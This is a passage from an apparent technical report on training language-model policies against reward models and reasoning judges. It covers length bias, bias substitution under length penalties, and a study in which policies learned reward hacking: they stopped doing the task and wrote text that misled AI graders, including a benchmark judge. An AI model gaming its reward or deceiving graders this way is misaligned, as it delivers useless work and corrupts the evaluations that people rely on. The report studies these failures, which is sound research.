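MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, describes this kind of length bias in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). It trained its M1 model partly on 25,000 general tasks that simple rules could not grade reliably. On tasks with a known answer, a generative reward model checked whether M1's answer agreed with it. On open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the reward model compared M1's answer with a reference answer and scored it −1, 0 or 1.

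MiniMax tested its reward models on human-labelled examples before using them, and took steps against position bias in the models' training data. The reward models still preferred longer outputs to concise ones that may have been better. The team varied answer length in the training data, added adversarial examples and refined the architecture, but reports that such offline measures "frequently failed to prevent length bias during RL training".

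The team therefore monitored output length while training M1. If outputs grew longer without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning, the team recalibrated the reward model. It also clipped and normalised the rewards so that extreme scores had less influence.

MiniMax is describing its own work and gives no figures for the bias, such as how much the outputs grew. It also does not report how often it recalibrated or what happened in a run without monitoring. The account is good evidence that offline checks can miss length bias, but it does not show how large the problem was or how well the remedy worked. MiniMax does not say whether it trained these reward models with reinforcement learning, so they may differ from RM-R1 and J1.

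NVIDIA takes similar precautions with a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model compares every pair of answers to a prompt. The team adjusts the rewards for length and adds a bonus for concise answers that are good enough, because token use otherwise grows rapidly. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports that verbosity increased considerably during reinforcement learning. The team controlled this partly by raising the length penalties in the part of training that uses a generative reward model. The model being trained was learning many kinds of task at once, so the judge may not have caused the increase.

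Length control makes it harder to interpret runs that train a model against a judge. *R-Align*, for example, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against its generative reward models with length control in place, so stable answer lengths in that run would not show that the judge is neutral about length.

Scalar reward models can cause the same growth. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes training Qwen3 policies with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. In one comparison, the average answer grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens while the score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. In another, it grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens and the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. The paper's method, which rescales the reward according to length, scored 85.9 with 1,377 tokens in the first comparison and 44.1 with 859 tokens in the second, so the policy did not need the extra length to improve.

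This result raises doubts about how well offline tests predict the effects of training. In the previous section's padding tests, several recent scalar models, from this family and one other, scored shorter mathematics solutions higher, so a developer relying on those tests might have expected answers to shrink.

### Think-RM: similar quality, longer answers

Hong and colleagues tested their reasoning reward model, Think-RM, on benchmarks and also used it to train policies. They started every judge and every policy from Llama 3.1 8B and trained the policies with GRPO on 3,000 prompts. The baselines were a scalar reward model and two generative judges that write short explanations, one trained on explanations written by people and the other on explanations written by a language model.

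Think-RM outputs a comparison, but GRPO normally needs a score for each answer, so the team had Think-RM compare the four answers to a prompt with one another and gave each answer an advantage based on the sum of its wins and losses. One version of Think-RM names only the winner, while the other also rates how much better the winner is, from 1 to 3. For the first version, the team divided each verdict by the length of its reasoning, on the theory that long reasoning indicates a close call. A verdict after 500 tokens therefore counted twice as much as one after 1,000.

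GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' answers with a baseline model's on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a policy would win if its answers were no longer than the baseline's.

| Reward model used in training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 31.1 | 24.5 | |
| Scalar | 33.1 | 27.5 | +0.2% |
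| Short explanations, learned from people | 40.3 | 31.9 | +6% |
| Short explanations, learned from a model | 41.1 | 31.7 | +5% |
| Think-RM, winner only | 47.2 | 31.6 | +24% |
| Think-RM, with strength of preference | 42.7 | 31.9 | +12% |

The policy trained against the winner-only Think-RM had the highest win rate, at least 6 points above policies trained against judges that write short explanations. That lead disappears when AlpacaEval controls for length. Compared with short explanations, long reasoning before the verdict therefore made the policy's answers longer with no visible gain in quality.

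Hong and colleagues attribute the similar length-controlled results to the judges' similar accuracy on this kind of prompt, about 65% for Think-RM and 64% for a judge with short explanations. They don't examine why the answers grew longer. Think-RM may favour length, or the policy may have learned to include more useful material, and average length alone can't show which. The growth is still a warning, because it happened even though the same team reports strong results for Think-RM on RM-Bench.

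The comparison with the scalar model is less informative because the team used that model with ordinary GRPO and the generative judges with the new pairwise method. The 4-point gap in length-controlled win rate could therefore come from the judge or from the method. The developers also ran these tests themselves, with GPT-4 as the only grader.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

A developer who sees answers getting longer might penalize length in the reward. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this can push the policy towards another bias, which they call reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confident wording and flattery are correlated with one another and partly with quality. If a policy can no longer gain reward by writing more, it can still gain reward by sounding more certain.

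Their simplest example of a fix subtracts g × length from the reward, where g measures how strongly the reward depends on length in the test answers. On those answers, the corrected reward has no remaining linear dependence on length, because the developer calculated g from them. The relationship may be different in the answers that the policy writes later. The outcome then depends on what happens to quality and to the other biases:

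| | Other biases stay the same | Another bias grows |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Successful fix | Success with a side effect |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench is such a score. The proof uses four cases that have the same reward model, fix and test data and differ only in the starting policy, yet training leads to a different outcome in each.

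The theorem shows that such cases can exist, but not that they are common. The paper's training experiment provides a real example. Llama 3.2 3B was trained with GRPO for 600 steps against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with four runs at each of three length penalty levels. At the highest level, every 100 tokens reduced the reward by 8 points.

As the penalty rose from zero to that level, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but it fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers to factual questions. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 but became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change.

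It is less clear how the length penalty leads to errors. The authors suggest that it discourages hedging, and the scalar models in the previous section gave hedged answers lower scores. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the 15-point loss of accuracy. A model penalized for length may also make more mistakes because it writes less before settling on an answer.

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published fixes on five reward models. Each model chose the best of several answers, which is a milder form of optimisation than training. One fix estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that trend from the reward. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all answers were pooled.

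A reward model, however, chooses among answers to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation made the fix look more successful than it was. Within prompts, the four strongest models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this new bias was larger than the original one. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, all five models favoured longer answers after the fix, and for one model the accuracy of the chosen solutions fell by 3.6 points.

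The authors surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found none with the evidence needed to confirm a successful fix. Twelve reported better policies but did not track whether other biases had grown. The authors recommend optimising against the corrected reward model and measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers.

The formal argument covers any numerical reward, including one from a generative model. But the training experiment used a scalar model, and the authors mention no reasoning reward model when describing the re-tests, so it is still unclear whether a judge that writes out its reasoning is less prone to substitution. The concern does apply to RM-R1's OffsetBias pairs and J1's consistency reward, because both target known biases and their developers evaluated the results on fixed pairs.

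### Training policies against judges with and without reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of judge most directly. The team, from Meta and Yale, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b score about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. They treated those scores as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce them.

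The non-reasoning judges were trained to output only the score. The reasoning judges were trained first to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then with GRPO. Their reward was 1 − (error² ÷ 81), so a score off by one point got 0.99 and a score off by three got 0.89. The team then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, and used gpt-oss-120b to grade the policies during training.

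The table compares each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers, where 100 is perfect, with what happened in training.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Never became high |
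| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Never became high |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers poorly predicted how well it worked for training. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but only training against the smaller judge produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. Nearly all the policies eventually scored close to the maximum from the judge they were trained against. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

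The high scores that appear to favour reasoning judges were misleading. Scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The team read the answers of the policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B and found that it had stopped doing the task and was writing text that misled the grader about their quality. The team found this strategy consistently in the 100 examples it inspected. It rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to counter the strategy, without success.

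The strategy also worked on a grader that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons, which placed it above DeepSeek-R1 and just below OpenAI's o3. A second policy, trained against a pairwise reasoning judge, used a similar kind of deception and scored almost as high as o3 on the benchmark's hard prompts too.

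The two-judge test in *Rubric Dropout* can miss this failure, because the judges' scores diverge only if the stronger judge detects the bad answers. Here both judges' scores rose together while the answers became useless. The imitation stage may explain this, since a small judge trained to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses too. A policy that learns to exploit those weaknesses would then get high scores from both judges.

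The experiment's judges trained with reinforcement learning alone are the most relevant to this report's four models, because JudgeLRM and J1 also learned from rewards without first imitating a stronger model's reasoning. Training against these judges led to reward hacking much like that from non-reasoning judges. RM-R1's Qwen-Instruct version is closer to the judges that first imitated a stronger model. The parallel is imperfect because J1 and RM-R1 compare two answers, while the experiment's judges score a single answer.

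Some results suggest that reasoning offers partial protection. With 1.7-billion-parameter judges, the policies trained against the reasoning version reached a higher peak score from gpt-oss-120b and then declined less. Another experiment varied the length of the 8-billion-parameter judge's reasoning. Policies trained against a judge that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning showed more severe reward hacking than those trained against one that averaged 200. The judge that averaged about 980 tokens led to the highest scores from gpt-oss-120b, but those scores are no longer proof that the answers are good.

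The late change also casts doubt on results from short training runs, which may end before the policy learns to exploit the judge's weakness. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained a policy against their generative reward model for only 90 steps, though steps differ in size between studies.

### Policies trained with RM-R1

Liu, Yu and colleagues point out that the papers introducing DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1, J1 and JudgeLRM tested the judges on fixed benchmarks and did not systematically study policy training. One obstacle is the compute required. A pointwise judge scores eight answers in eight judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders. In the team's own experiments, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a pointwise one.

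Developers of competing reward models have used RM-R1 as a baseline in policy training. *R3* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy, then used GPT-4.1-mini to grade its answers. It used direct preference optimization on an existing dataset of answer pairs because RM-R1 can only compare answers. This method can show whether RM-R1's preferences are useful for training, but not whether RM-R1 stays reliable under sustained optimisation, because RM-R1 never judges the policy's own new answers and the policy therefore cannot learn to produce ones that RM-R1 overrates.
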